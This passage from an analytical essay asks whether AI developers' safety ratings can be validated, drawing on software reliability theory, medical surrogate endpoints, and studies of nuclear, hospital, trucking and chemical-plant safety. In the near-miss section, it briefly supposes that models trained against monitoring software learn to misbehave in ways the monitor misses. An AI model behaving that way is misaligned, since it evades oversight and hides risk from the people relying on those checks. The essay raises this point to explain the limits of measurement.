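All these calculations give an old company-year the same weight as a recent one. Under IEC 61508, an engineering standard for safety-related electronic systems, past operation counts as evidence only for an identical system in identical conditions of use (Salako, Strigini and Zhao, 2021, *Conservative Confidence Bounds in Safety, from Generalised Claims of Improvement*). Frontier developers change their models and safeguards every few months, so almost none of the 36 company-years would qualify.

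Salako and colleagues consider this rule too harsh. They argue that small changes rarely make a system much less reliable, so old experience keeps some of its relevance, although it is hard to say how much. If systems change so fast that experience loses half its relevance every year, for example, a company's record is worth at most 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 2 years, however long the company has existed. Nine companies together then never have more than 18 effective company-years, and the upper bound never falls below about 15% a year. For the nine companies to reach 3,000 effective company-years, experience would have to keep 99.7% of its relevance from one year to the next.

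Old evidence can keep its full value if we have good reason to believe that the new system is at least as safe as the old one, for example because engineers removed known defects and changed nothing else. Salako and colleagues show how to include this belief, and some doubt about it, in a calculation. But a new AI model is usually more capable than the one it replaces, so a failure that used to be harmless may have become dangerous. If last year's model knew too little to help anyone build a biological weapon, its clean record is almost no evidence that the safeguards on this year's model would prevent such help.

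### Software that must almost never fail

Aviation ran into this problem decades ago. The usual requirement for an airliner's most critical systems is less than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) calculates how long engineers would have to test software to confirm such a figure. The NASA paper assumes a failure probability of one in a billion for a ten-hour flight, or an average of about ten billion hours between failures. With 10,000 copies running at once, testers would wait an average of 114 years for one failure. Fixing bugs during testing and extrapolating the improvement doesn't help much. For one program, the trend implied that testers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the target, and that finding the last one alone would take about 340,000 years.

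A yearly risk of 1 in 1,000 is about 1.1 in ten million per hour, at the edge of what Butler and Finelli call ultrareliability. An AI developer can measure some kinds of model failure much more easily by running many copies of a model and testing each quickly, but it can't run many copies of the whole company, including its staff, network and managers under pressure to release something.

Butler and Finelli also explained why backups are easy to overrate. If three versions of a program vote on each answer, the system fails only when at least two are wrong together. If each version fails once in 10,000 hours and the failures are independent, the system should fail about three times in 100 million hours. But if the versions actually fail together once in 100,000 hours, a year of testing would probably reveal no joint failure, and the engineers would still believe the system was more than 300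 times as safe as it is. In an experiment by Knight and Leveson with 27 versions of a program, joint failures were much more common than independence predicted. An AI developer with a refusal filter, a monitoring system and a security team has three defences, and a rating may give credit for each, but their combined value depends on how often the same attack defeats all three.

This argument also limits comparisons. According to Butler and Finelli, experiments can show which of two methods produces better software at low or moderate reliability, but the ranking might reverse where failures are extremely rare. Similarly, developers with fewer everyday incidents may not be the best at avoiding catastrophe.

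Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, reached much the same conclusion by a Bayesian route, which starts from a prior belief about the failure rate and updates it as evidence comes in. Someone who starts out with no real opinion and sees software run for a time *t*₀ without failure should give it a chance of

*t*₀ / (*t*₀ + *t*)

of running for a further time *t*. Setting *t* equal to *t*₀ gives one half. By this reasoning, four years without an AI catastrophe would give even odds of four more. Littlewood and Strigini admit that complete ignorance is an unrealistic starting point, but a more confident one creates its own difficulty. To believe after 1,000 hours of testing that software has an even chance of lasting a million hours, one must already have thought so before the test. In their example, the required prior chance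 was 46%.

Littlewood and Strigini examined whether evidence of good process could justify such a strong prior. They considered a development method that has succeeded in all *n* projects so far. With no earlier opinion about the method, the expected chance of success next time is (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2), so after five successes the chance of failure is still 1 in 7. This estimate assumes that the next project resembles the earlier ones, but they noted that no convincing measure of similarity existed for software. It also assumes that somebody has established that the earlier products were that reliable, which is the original problem. They concluded that process evidence supported "only modest claims", and that combining it with a long, clean test would raise confidence, but not dramatically.

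Systems built this way may still be very safe. Telephone switches in the Bell system reportedly met a limit of three minutes of downtime a year until a large outage in January 1990. But developers who have achieved extreme reliability cannot know it until the product has been in use for a very long time. Aviation regulators therefore replaced their request for a demonstrated software failure rate with one for evidence of good development practice. AI safety ratings use roughly the same kind of evidence.

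Littlewood and Strigini disagree with people who have used their argument to defend that policy on the grounds that there is no point in demanding an impossible proof. In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (Littlewood and Strigini, 2011), they wrote that there was still little hard evidence that the recommended practices worked, and that users of IEC 61508 could not agree on what compliance with it showed about a finished system. They wanted engineers to collect that evidence, and worried that a scheme based on compliance gives them little reason to. Good practice probably reduces risk, for AI developers as for aircraft makers, but a rating requires an estimate of how much, and neither 1993 paper offers a way to get one from the practices alone.

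### Conservative Bayesian methods

Later work has made the Bayesian approach easier to use. Ordinary Bayesian inference needs a probability for every possible failure rate, and few experts can defend such a detailed belief. In *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems*, Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues (2011) ask the expert for just one statement, such as "I am 90% sure that the risk is at most 1 in 1,000". They then find the most pessimistic conclusion that fits both the statement and the record.

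Suppose a developer claims that its risk is at most *y*, and let *x* be the probability that the claim is false. Before any operation, the worst case is that the risk is exactly *y* if the claim is true and failure is certain if it is false, so the overall chance of failure is *x* + *y* − *xy*. A regulator who is 90% sure that a developer's yearly risk is at most 1 in 1,000 has *x* = 0.1 and *y* = 0.001, and must allow for a risk of about 10% in the first year, almost all of it from doubt about the claim. Strigini (2025) gives a similar example in slides, where a 90% chance that the risk is one in ten million and a 10% chance that it is 1 in 100 make a total risk of about 1 in 1,000. Such doubt is reasonable even after an expensive assessment. Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2024), in *How to reason about Risk, given Inevitable Doubt*, cite the Boeing 737 MAX and Fukushima as examples of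 how badly assessments can fail.

A clean record improves matters, because it rules out the very worst possibilities. After *n* years without a catastrophe, the worst-case risk for the next year is the largest value, over all risks *z* greater than *y*, of

[*y*(1 − *y*)ⁿ(1 − *x*) + *z*(1 − *z*)ⁿ*x*] / [(1 − *y*)ⁿ(1 − *x*) + (1 − *z*)ⁿ*x*].

For the regulator's developer, this is about 1% after four clean years, still ten times the claimed risk, and about 0.5% after ten. A longer clean record never brings the result below the 1 in 1,000 in the original statement unless the regulator also makes a statement about smaller risks.

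A safe record too short to demonstrate a very low accident rate can still support confidence in a limited period of further operation. *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety from past safe operation* (Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini, 2022) applies this idea to self-driving vehicles. Showing with 95% confidence that they kill no more people per mile than the average American driver would take 275 million miles without a death, or 69 million for someone already 90% confident that they are a hundred times safer than that target. The paper instead calculates how much longer a fleet can run before the risk of an accident becomes unacceptable. Someone who is 92% sure at the start that the vehicles have no dangerous design fault can be 95% sure that no such fault will cause an accident over a further distance five times what the fleet has already driven safely.

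A growing fleet uses up that allowance faster. If the number of vehicles rises steadily from zero, the fleet will do five times as much driving as it has already done in only √6 − 1, or about 1.45, times the period so far, so one clean year supports about 17 more months. This suggests releasing an AI model to a few users first and letting the number grow only as fast as the model's record justifies.

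Frontier AI will often fail to meet the method's conditions. The method applies only between upgrades, unless good evidence shows that an upgrade did not reduce safety. A single accident wipes out the confidence gained so far. The method also requires confidence at the start. To be 95% sure that vehicles will drive a hundred times as far as they already have without an accident, one must have been about 95% sure at the outset that they had no dangerous fault.

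Regulators can also lower the reliability they require, so that less evidence is needed to demonstrate it. The original requirement for the shutdown software at Britain's Sizewell B nuclear reactor was no more than one failure in 10,000 demands. Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues recount that experts could not agree that the evidence supported this, so the regulators accepted 1 in 1,000, partly because a simpler hardware system provided a backup. Extensive testing later supported the weaker claim. For AI, adding an independent safeguard, such as a limit on what a model can reach over the network, may improve safety more than trying again to prove that the developer is extremely reliable.

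### Surrogate endpoints

The alternative to waiting for catastrophes is to count something more common. If badly rated companies average 20 near misses a year and well-rated ones 10, the formula for comparing two rates requires fewer than three company-years in each group. Medical researchers use a surrogate endpoint for the same reason. It is a measure, such as blood pressure, that stands in for an outcome they would have to wait much longer to see, such as death. Prentice (1989), in *Surrogate endpoints in clinical trials*, proposed a strict definition: a test of whether a treatment affects the surrogate must also be a valid test of whether it affects the true outcome. Researchers usually check four conditions, which *Short-Term Relapse Quantitation as a Fully Surrogate Endpoint for Long-Term Sustained Progression* lists for a trial in multiple sclerosis:

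- The treatment improves the true outcome.
- The treatment improves the surrogate.
- The surrogate and the true outcome are correlated.
- Among patients with the same value of the surrogate, the treatment makes no further difference to the true outcome.

The last condition is the most demanding because the treatment's whole effect must pass through the surrogate. In symbols, λ(*t* | *S*, *Z*) = λ(*t* | *S*), where λ is the rate at which the true outcome occurs at time *t*, *S* is the history of the surrogate and *Z* is the treatment.

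The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) shows what can happen when a surrogate does not capture a treatment's full effect on the outcome. Evidence supported the second and third conditions for encainide and flecainide, two of the three drugs tested, because they suppressed extra heartbeats, which are correlated with death. Yet patients on these drugs died at more than twice the rate of patients on placebo, so the drugs must have affected survival in some way that the count of extra beats did not reflect.

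### What the criteria would demand of a near-miss count

When Prentice's criteria are applied to AI, good safety practices are the treatment, the number of near misses is the surrogate and catastrophe is the true outcome. The criteria require that better practices reduce both near misses and catastrophes, and that companies with more near misses have more catastrophes. They also require that, among companies with the same number of near misses, better practices make no further difference to the risk of catastrophe. In effect, this last condition means that a near miss must be equally likely to turn into a catastrophe at every company.

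Near misses are probably not equally likely to become catastrophes at every company, because many safety practices exist to stop a small event from becoming a large one. Suppose a badly rated company has 20 near misses a year, each with a 1 in 2,000 chance of becoming a catastrophe, so its yearly risk is about 1 in 100. A well-rated company has 10 near misses, but its staff have rehearsed their response and can cut off an intruder quickly, so each has only a 1 in 10,000 chance and the yearly risk is about 1 in 1,000. Someone comparing only the counts would conclude that the second company is twice as safe, when it is ten times as safe.

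The error can also go the other way. The first company might halve its count by fixing only the harmless faults, which would leave its risk at 1 in 100. Or it might train its models until they stop doing whatever the monitoring software catches. If the models learned to misbehave in ways that the software misses, the count would fall while the risk rose, as in CAST.

A usable count would therefore have to separate events by type and by how close they came to disaster, which is the aim of precursor analysis, a method from nuclear safety. In *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, Salako and Muhammad (2026) studied records of a vehicle's safety monitor, which can fail by braking needlessly or by failing to brake. They found that combining the two failures in the records can lead to dangerously optimistic conclusions, even when the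 assessor tries to use the records conservatively. A single total of "security incidents" that counts false alarms and missed intrusions equally could mislead an AI safety rater in the same way.

Few medical surrogates meet Prentice's standard either. *Developing retinal biomarkers of neurological disease* calls it very high and probably unrealistic, and *Reporting of surrogate endpoints in randomised controlled trial reports (CONSORT-Surrogate)* describes the criteria as conceptually important but of limited practical use. *Bayesian meta‐analytical methods to incorporate multiple surrogate endpoints in drug development process* points out that meeting the criteria doesn't prove cause and effect, because something else may cause both the surrogate and the outcome. For example, reckless management could produce both near misses and catastrophes, so a company that reduced its near misses without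 changing its management might be no safer.

Medical researchers therefore often ask the easier question of whether, across many trials, treatments with a larger effect on the surrogate also have a larger effect on the outcome. Safety researchers could similarly compare many efforts to reduce near misses and check whether the more successful ones also prevented more disasters. Frontier AI has had no disasters to use in that comparison, but some older industries have had many.

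## Studies of other industries: do process scores track results?

Frontier AI has too few developers and too short a record to show whether good practices lead to fewer failures. Nuclear plants, hospitals and trucking companies provide better evidence because there are many of them and problems occur regularly. Researchers have compared process scores with results in all three industries. Organisations with better scores usually had better results, but the differences were often small, and a few indicators did not predict results.

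### Safety culture at nuclear plants

Safety culture means the shared beliefs and habits that determine how much attention an organisation pays to safety. Morrow, Koves and Barnes (2014), in *Exploring the relationship between safety culture and safety performance*, tested whether it is related to how well US nuclear plants run. In summer 2010, they invited about 100 randomly chosen people at each site to take an online survey, and got usable answers from 2,876 people at 63 sites, 97% of those operating. Respondents rated 110 statements from 1 to 7, including one about whether safety takes priority over production at their station. The analysis used 60 of these statements.

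The researchers averaged the answers for each site and compared the averages with 11 measures of performance for 2010 and for 2011. These included unplanned emergency reactor shutdowns, problems found by Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) inspectors, workers' complaints to the NRC, human errors, chemical impurities in plant systems, and worker accidents. The overall culture score had a statistically significant correlation with six of the measures in 2010 and seven in 2011. These correlations ranged from −0.26 to −0.45, and all were in the expected direction, meaning that sites with better culture scores tended to have fewer problems.

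Squaring a correlation gives the share of variance that two measures have in common. A correlation of −0.45 means the culture score accounts for about 20% of the differences between sites, and −0.26 means about 7%. The rest comes from other causes or from chance. The correlation for 2010 was −0.37. If both measures follow a bell curve, the plant with the better culture score in a randomly chosen pair would have had fewer unplanned shutdowns about 62% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

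The researchers made 220 comparisons, 22 using the overall score and the rest using the nine factors they split it into. At the usual 5% significance threshold, chance alone would produce about one false result for the overall score and about 11 in total. The study has 13 significant results for the overall score and almost a hundred in total, so luck is a poor explanation for the whole pattern, though it could explain many of the individual results. The strictest common correction divides the 5% threshold by the number of comparisons. For the overall score, this raises the correlation needed from about 0.25 to 0.38. Only two of the 13 results are that strong, those for inspectors' findings in 2010 and chemical impurities in 2011.

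The accident rate for workers was the only measure not significantly correlated with the overall score in either year. But its 2011 correlation was −0.25, just short of the threshold, while another measure counted as significant at −0.26, so the difference between them means little.

A more serious weakness is that some of the performance measures also consist of people's opinions about the plant. The nine factors accounted for 52% of the variance in workers' complaints to the NRC in 2010 and 48% in 2011, by far the strongest results in the study. Nine factors unrelated to complaints would account for about 15% by chance across 63 sites. Workers who distrust their managers will probably both rate the culture badly and complain to the regulator, so this result may show little about physical safety.

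Unplanned shutdowns are better evidence because whether a reactor shut down isn't a matter of judgment. However, the survey ran from June to August 2010, and staff at plants that had already had a bad year may have rated the culture lower because of it. The comparison with 2011 avoids this problem, and there the correlation was −0.27. Morrow and colleagues also didn't check whether the survey improves on a forecast from the plant's own shutdown record, which an insurer already has.

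Two of the three authors worked for the NRC and the third for INPO, the industry body that grades plants. They call their results exploratory and say they can't establish cause and effect. INPO owns the survey data, so outsiders can't easily repeat the analysis.

Their results are similar to those in other industries, where the reviews they cite found correlations of −0.22 to −0.39 between safety culture and accidents or injuries. The correlations with safe behaviour were stronger, at 0.43 to 0.61, but employees reported their own behaviour. Employees who want to give a good impression can do so when answering about both safety culture and their behaviour, which would raise the correlation.

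Other nuclear studies are older and weaker. *An Initial Empirical Analysis of Nuclear Power Plant Organization* (Olson, McLaughlin and colleagues, 1984) used 1981 data from about two-thirds of US plants. Plants with fewer layers of management, more departments and better coordination between them tended to perform more safely, though the pattern differed between measures. *Predictive Validity of Leading Indicators* (Ayres, Wreathall and Merritt, 2001) examined two plants for leading indicators, meaning measures that get worse before performance does. Only one plant had data good enough for statistics. That plant had larger repair backlogs and spent less on training before an outage that went badly than before one that went well. The finding is plausible, but it rests on only those two outages. Results during normal operation were contradictory, partly because the plants had become so well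 run that their performance varied little.

### Items that everybody passes

Personal responsibility for safety, one of the nine factors in the 2010 nuclear survey, was a poor predictor. It correlated significantly in only 4 of its 22 comparisons, compared with 15 for decision-making. Respondents gave it an average of 6.54 out of 7, since few people would deny that they have a responsibility to raise safety concerns. Morrow et al. suggest that people answer more favourably about themselves than about their colleagues or their organisation. As a result, the site averages barely differed. About 70% of the variation between them was noise from surveying only some of the staff, compared with about 20% for management commitment to safety.

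The same thing happens with items that an organisation either passes or fails. If a share *q* of organisations passes, the item's variance is *q*(1 − *q*), which is 0.25 when half pass and about 0.01 when 99% do. An item that hardly varies can't account for much of the variation in anything else. XSTest is already close to this limit, since most models in the AI Safety Index score at least 0.90 on it. An item that awards a point for publishing a safety framework will also stop separating developers once they all publish one.

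A practice that everyone follows can't predict who will do better, but it may still be essential. Every US reactor, for example, has an emergency shutdown system and needs one. A regulator should require such practices of everyone, but an insurer who wants to set different premiums needs items that some developers fail.

### Hospitals: treatment given and patients who died

US hospitals report how often they give recommended treatments, such as aspirin to patients who arrive with a heart attack. Medicare, the public insurance programme that covers older Americans, publishes the results. *Relationship between Medicare's Hospital Compare performance measures and mortality rates* (Werner and Bradlow, 2006) compared ten of these process measures with death rates at 3,657 hospitals in 2004, adjusted for how ill the patients were.

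Among heart attack patients, the 30-day death rate was 0.6 percentage points lower at hospitals at the 75th percentile of process scores than at those at the 25th, or one fewer death for every 167 patients. After a year, the difference was 1.2 points. For heart failure and pneumonia, the differences were between 0.1 and 0.5 points. Most of these differences, though small, were statistically significant because the study covered thousands of hospitals. A patient might reasonably care about a difference of one death in 167, but it is too small to identify which hospitals are good.

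In *Hospital Performance Measures and Quality of Care*, Werner, Bradlow and Asch (2008) then asked where the difference came from. Clinical trials had already shown how many lives the recommended treatments save, so the researchers could calculate how much lower mortality should be at hospitals that gave them more often. For most of the heart attack measures, the actual difference in one-year mortality was about three times the calculated one. Hospitals that reliably gave aspirin must also have done other things well that the measures didn't cover.

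A process score can predict results more strongly than the scored practices affect them, because it also reflects general competence. This helps a rater until organisations start trying to raise their scores. A hospital that improved only the measured treatments could expect about a third of the benefit that the comparison between hospitals suggests. If many hospitals did this, the scores would also become a worse guide to which hospitals were competent in other ways. Similarly, a developer that rehearses its incident response because its managers are careful is probably careful about other things too, but one that rehearses to raise its score may not be.

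Medicare's public reporting doesn't seem to have saved many lives. A later study by researchers at Cornell and the University of Michigan, described in Reason's *Medicare's Public Reporting Initiative Fails to Reduce Mortality*, found that deaths fell no faster after reporting began than before.

### Hospitals: does accreditation predict anything?

Accreditation is closer to what the Standards Authority for Frontier AI might offer. Hospitals pay a private organisation, usually The Joint Commission, to inspect them and certify that they meet its standards. Inspectors look mostly at structure and process. *Association between patient outcomes and accreditation in US hospitals* (Lam, Figueroa and colleagues, 2018) compared 3,337 accredited hospitals with 1,063 that state agencies had inspected instead, using data from about 4.2 million Medicare admissions. The study received no outside funding.

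For 15 common medical conditions, 10.2% of patients at accredited hospitals died within 30 days, compared with 10.6% at other hospitals. For six kinds of surgery, 30-day mortality was 2.4% in both groups. A slightly smaller share of medical patients at accredited hospitals were readmitted within 30 days (22.4% compared with 23.2%), but patients rated accredited hospitals slightly worse. Hospitals accredited by The Joint Commission did not have lower mortality than those accredited by its smaller competitors.

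Lam and colleagues' conclusion that accreditation is not associated with lower mortality is a little too strong, because their data are compatible with a benefit about as large as the differences that Werner and Bradlow found, as well as with almost none. The difference for medical conditions was 0.4 percentage points, equivalent to one death in 250 patients, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.1 to 0.8 points. It missed significance only because the researchers had set a stricter threshold to allow for several comparisons.

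The comparison group limits the study more. State agencies had inspected all of the hospitals in it, so the study can only show whether private accreditation is better than state inspection, not what inspection itself achieves. These hospitals were also mostly small and rural. The researchers adjusted for this, and noted that richer hospitals are more likely to choose accreditation, which should have made accreditation look better than it is.

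Pellegrini (2019) defended accreditation in a column for the American College of Surgeons by counting studies. Of 170 published articles with a statistical analysis, 135 had results that favoured accreditation or certification and only 4 had results against it. The count is weak evidence because it gives a careful study the same weight as a poor one and journals are more likely to publish positive results. Some studies compare accreditation with other process measures. Schmaltz, Williams and colleagues (2011), most of whom worked for The Joint Commission, did this in *Hospital Performance Trends on National Quality Measures*. Such a comparison can show that hospitals with good process by one standard also have good process by another, but not that fewer patients die.

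Studies of patients' outcomes are also mostly positive. A systematic review, *The impact of hospital accreditation on the quality of healthcare*, covers 24 of them; 15 reported a benefit and 5 did not. Some of the positive studies, from the US and Denmark, found lower mortality in hospitals that complied more fully with the standards. A graded score may therefore be more useful than a certificate that most hospitals hold. However, *Hospital accreditation in Mexico fails to improve the quality of healthcare* compares hospitals before and after accreditation and reports no consistent improvement and a rise in deaths. The researchers suggest that accredited hospitals may have started to receive sicker patients, but are not sure.

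The best evidence that staff behaviour affects results comes from the inspections themselves. The Joint Commission doesn't announce its visits, so patients who arrive during an inspection should be about as ill as those who arrive shortly before or after. *Patient mortality during unannounced accreditation surveys* (Barnett, Olenski and Jena, 2017) compared these groups at 1,984 hospitals. In inspection weeks, 7.03% of patients died within 30 days of admission, versus 7.21% in the three weeks on either side. The adjusted difference was 0.12 percentage points overall and 0.38 points at major teaching hospitals, and it disappeared after the inspectors left.

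The researchers couldn't tell what staff did differently, because infections and other measures of safety didn't change. If staff are more careful while inspectors are in the building, the inspectors see better care than patients usually get. The same problem could affect anyone who grades organisations by visiting them.

### Trucking: scores checked against later crashes

The US system for scoring trucking companies has been tested the way an AI insurer would want, by calculating scores first and counting accidents afterwards. The Federal Motor Carrier Safety Administration (FMCSA) oversees about half a million companies that run trucks and buses. Inspectors check more than 3 million vehicles a year, mostly at the roadside, for up to 899 violations. FMCSA sorts the violations into six categories, gives more weight to recent and serious ones, and ranks each company against others with a similar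 number of inspections. A seventh category covers past crashes. Companies that rank badly enough in a category get an alert, which can lead to a warning letter, an investigation or, in extreme cases, closure.

The Federal Motor Carrier Safety Administration (FMCSA) calculated scores from 2009 and 2010 data and compared them with crashes from January 2011 to June 2012. The results appear in the National Academies' *Improving Motor Carrier Safety Measurement* (2017), a review that Congress ordered. The average for all companies was 3.43 crashes per 100 vehicles.

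| Category in which companies had an alert | Later crashes per 100 vehicles | Difference from average |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe driving | 6.62 | +93% |
| Past crashes | 6.34 | +85% |
| Driving too many hours | 6.26 | +83% |
| Vehicle maintenance | 5.65 | +65% |
| Drugs and alcohol | 4.61 | +34% |
| Hazardous materials | 4.49 | +31% |
| Driver fitness | 3.11 | −9% |

The differences in crash rates were much larger than the differences in the hospital studies. Violations for unsafe driving, such as speeding, predicted future crashes slightly better than past crashes did. Companies with alerts in several categories had higher crash rates than those with an alert in only one. Companies with no alerts had 2.69 crashes per 100 vehicles, and those with five or more had 7.17.

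Worse scores on driver fitness, which covers things like licences and medical certificates, went with lower crash rates, and studies by outside researchers also found the measure a weak or misleading indicator. Part of the reason is that the system compares very different businesses. When FMCSA looked only at hired carriers that mainly run trucks with trailers, companies with a driver fitness alert had 7.21 crashes per 100 vehicles, above the group's average of 5.20. This comparison left out companies that make many short trips, which rarely end in a serious crash. AI ratings face the same problem when developers have very different numbers of users.

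The scores also depend on where a company drives. For every speeding violation, inspectors in Texas recorded 321 violations for faulty lights, while those in Indiana recorded about two. Two equally careful companies can have different records because they drive through different states. Counts of AI incidents have the same weakness when one developer looks harder for incidents than another.

FMCSA learns very little from many of the items in the score. When the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, examined 750 of the violations, it found only 13 with a clear link to future crashes. Fewer than 1% of companies had committed 593 of them, so practically every company passed those items. The National Academies panel still considered the system reasonable, because a violation doesn't have to cause crashes to be useful. A company that neglects broken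 lights may neglect its brakes as well. This is the same argument as the one about aspirin, and it has the same weakness if companies fix only the lights.

Small companies are the hardest to score, mainly because they have few inspections. With only two trucks, a company's score is mostly noise. According to Heavy Duty Trucking, GAO complained that many companies FMCSA had labelled high-risk had not had a crash. This doesn't show that the label was wrong, because even a high-risk small company will usually have no crashes. A company with two trucks and twice the average crash rate has about an 87% chance of no crash over the period, compared with 93% for an average company of the same size.

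The National Academies review also gives conflicting figures for the vehicles operated by companies with an alert. In a later check, these companies made up 10.5% of all companies and had 46% of the next month's crashes. The review says they had 24.7% of the vehicles, but its own vehicle counts give 48%. They crashed nearly twice as often per vehicle as the average if 24.7% is right, but no more often than average if 48% is right. The 24.7% figure fits the other results much better, but an error this large in the main evidence for a scoring system should be corrected.

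The panel called much of the system "ad hoc" because experts had chosen its weights without enough testing. It recommended item response theory, a statistical method from educational testing that estimates how well each item separates good companies from bad ones. Heavy Duty Trucking reported that FMCSA tried the method and rejected it, partly because of its complexity. The Truckers Report quoted the agency's conclusion that the method "does not improve overall safety". The agency announced simpler changes in *Enhanced Carrier Safety Measurement System (SMS)* (2024), including merging the violations into 116 groups.

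The rejected method gives an item more weight when companies that fail it also tend to fail the others. This can make a score more reliable, but the method doesn't use crash data, so it would not have solved the main problem of finding out whether the score predicts crashes. That still requires comparing scores with crashes. The panel recommended that FMCSA also study how often its scores flag safe companies and miss dangerous ones.

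Computer security would be a natural place to repeat the trucking test, since it most closely matches the danger of stolen model weights. An insurer may hold both a company's answers about its security controls and its later claims. A good study would use answers given before any breach and adjust for the company's size and how attractive it is to attackers. Neither the insurer nor a seller of security ratings should fund the study, because both have an interest in showing that their scores work. The claims would still include only breaches that companies had noticed.

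### What carries over to AI developers

The best predictors were records of what people did at work, made by someone outside the company. Companies with alerts for unsafe driving or excessive hours had nearly twice the average crash rate. The opinions of ordinary nuclear plant staff were modestly correlated with shutdowns the following year. Differences in how often hospitals gave recommended treatments were associated with differences in mortality of around half a percentage point, and results barely differed between accredited and unaccredited hospitals. The studies measured these relationships in different units, so this ranking is only rough.

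Current AI ratings rely heavily on the weaker kinds of evidence. About half of the AI Safety Index's 37 indicators concern what companies disclose or what positions they take, and SaferAI scores only the text of safety frameworks. The closest AI equivalent of a speeding violation would be an outsider's record of how often a developer's agents break their instructions, or of how long its staff take to notice a staged break-in. The nuclear survey is also a reason to ask a random sample of each developer's staff about safety. The index sends its survey to the company, which has a strong incentive to rate itself highly, as the workers did when they gave themselves 6.54 out of 7.

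Researchers could not test such indicators as well on AI developers as they have in other industries, because there are too few companies. With nine companies, a correlation has to reach about 0.67 to be statistically significant, which is stronger than any in the nuclear study. Researchers would need about 55 companies to have an 80% chance of detecting a correlation of 0.37. Morrow and colleagues describe an earlier study with the same problem. Across 13 offshore oil and gas installations, better safety culture was associated with fewer accidents, but none of the correlations was significant.

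The other industries also have many more bad outcomes to count. US trucks and buses had 7,890 recorded crashes in one month of the FMCSA data, and about one in ten of the medical patients in the accreditation study died within 30 days. Their technology is also stable, since aspirin works the same way from one year to the next and a truck inspected in 2010 is much the same machine in 2011. Frontier developers change their models so often that a relationship found in one year's data could be out of date by the next.

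Suppose an AI rating nevertheless matched the nuclear survey's result for shutdowns in 2010, with a correlation of 0.37 between a developer's score and its freedom from small failures. By the earlier formula for two links, the rating's correlation with freedom from catastrophe could still be negative unless the second link, between freedom from small failures and freedom from catastrophe, were stronger than about 0.93. If practices affected catastrophes only through small failures, and the second link were 0.6, the rating's correlation with freedom from catastrophe would be 0.22, and the rating would account for about 5% of the variation in catastrophic risk.

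## Studies of near misses: do small events predict large ones?

In 1931, Herbert Heinrich, who worked for an American insurer, estimated that for every accident that caused a major injury, 29 similar ones caused minor injuries and 300 caused none. Safety managers usually draw these figures as a triangle with the major injury at the top, and conclude that a company can prevent the worst accidents by working on the many harmless ones at the bottom. The idea is still popular. *Safety Performance Improvement using Cultural Change* (Eccles, Manton and colleagues, 2019) applies the triangle to leaks and fires at chemical and oil plants, on the theory that the numbers of events at different levels are linked.

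If something like the accident triangle held for AI developers, a count of near misses could serve as a proxy for catastrophes that have not happened. But the triangle combines two claims, that small and large accidents occur in a stable ratio and that they have the same causes, and the ratio can be stable even if the causes differ.

Suppose a plant has 300 accidents a year, almost all of them harmless. Of these, 290 are slips on wet floors and 10 are gas leaks. A slip has a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing a major injury and a leak has a 1 in 10 chance. The plant should then expect about one major injury a year, as Heinrich's ratio implies. Eliminating every slip would prevent 97% of the accidents but only 3% of the major injuries, because the leaks cause 97% of those injuries.

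This is the main objection to the triangle, and how much it matters depends on the kind of accident. Wright, Dabekaussen and van der Schaaf (2007), in *Predicting the causes of SPAD incidents*, studied Dutch trains that passed red signals and found the same patterns of causes in accidents as in near misses. That supports Heinrich, but this type of accident favours his claim, because every case starts with the same mistake and whether another train is in the way is partly luck. The study also compared causes rather than companies, so it doesn't show that a railway whose drivers pass more red signals has more crashes.

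### Everyday injuries and chemical accidents

*Linking OII and RMP\*Info Data* (Elliott, Kleindorfer and colleagues, 2007) compared accident and injury records across organisations. US sites that store large amounts of certain toxic or flammable chemicals must report serious accidents to the Environmental Protection Agency. The researchers matched these reports for 1996 to 2000 with records of ordinary work injuries and illnesses at 1,086 sites. They counted a chemical accident as major if it killed someone, damaged the environment, forced neighbours to evacuate or stay indoors, or caused at least $100,000 of damage.

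The 53 sites with a major accident had 2.62 injuries and illnesses per 100 workers a year, 24% fewer than the 3.46 at the other sites. Differences between industries could explain this. Petrochemical plants, for example, have fewer injuries than poultry processors but far more chemicals that can explode.

To compare sites with similar hazards, Elliott and colleagues gave each site a hazard score. For each chemical, they divided the largest amount on site by the amount at which the reporting rule applies, took the logarithm to base 2, and added up the results. Doubling the stock of one chemical adds one point. Sites with higher scores tended to have lower injury rates (correlation −0.44). When they compared sites with similar scores, they found no statistically significant relationship between injuries and either major accidents (p = 0.091) or chemical accidents that hurt someone (p = 0.14).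 They also found none in separate analyses of food and chemical manufacturers.

Weak evidence suggested that sites with more than 10 injuries per 100 workers had more chemical accidents that hurt people. A very high injury rate may therefore be a warning, but a low rate doesn't show that a site is safe. Before the 2005 Texas City explosion, BP took falling injury rates as a sign that its refineries were safe, according to an independent panel quoted by Elliott and colleagues.

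With only 53 sites in the major accident group, the study could easily have missed a moderate relationship. It also compared injuries and accidents from the same five years, so it didn't test whether injuries predict later accidents. But there is a good reason to expect a weak relationship. Preventing injuries soon lowers a company's workers' compensation costs, whereas the savings from preventing an explosion are uncertain and may take decades to appear. A company can therefore become very good at preventing injuries while neglecting its pipes.

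European officials had reported that management failures contributed to more than 85% of major chemical accidents. That figure is hard to interpret, because management may have failed just as often at sites without accidents. *Predicting and Confirming the Effectiveness of Systems* (Rosenthal, Kleindorfer and Elliott, 2006), an earlier paper by some of the same researchers, therefore recommended case-control studies as a better way to find out which practices matter. These studies compare sites that have had an accident with sites that haven't. They suit rare events because researchers start with the accidents instead of waiting for them, though they still need several accidents.

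Injury rates are also very noisy. In *The Statistical Invalidity of TRIR as a Measure of Safety Performance*, Hallowell, Quashne and colleagues (2020) analysed 17 years of data on the standard American measure, the number of recordable injuries per 200,000 hours worked (about 100 full-time workers for a year). They found no discernible association with deaths, and concluded that recordable injuries occur almost entirely at random. A company with 500 workers and a true annual rate of 1 injury per 100 workers should expect five injuries a year, but chance alone could give it anything from one to ten, so its published rate could vary from 0.2 to 2.0 with no change in safety. Noise of this size would also hide a weak relationship with deaths, so one may exist, but an insurer couldn't use it to judge a single company from its figures.

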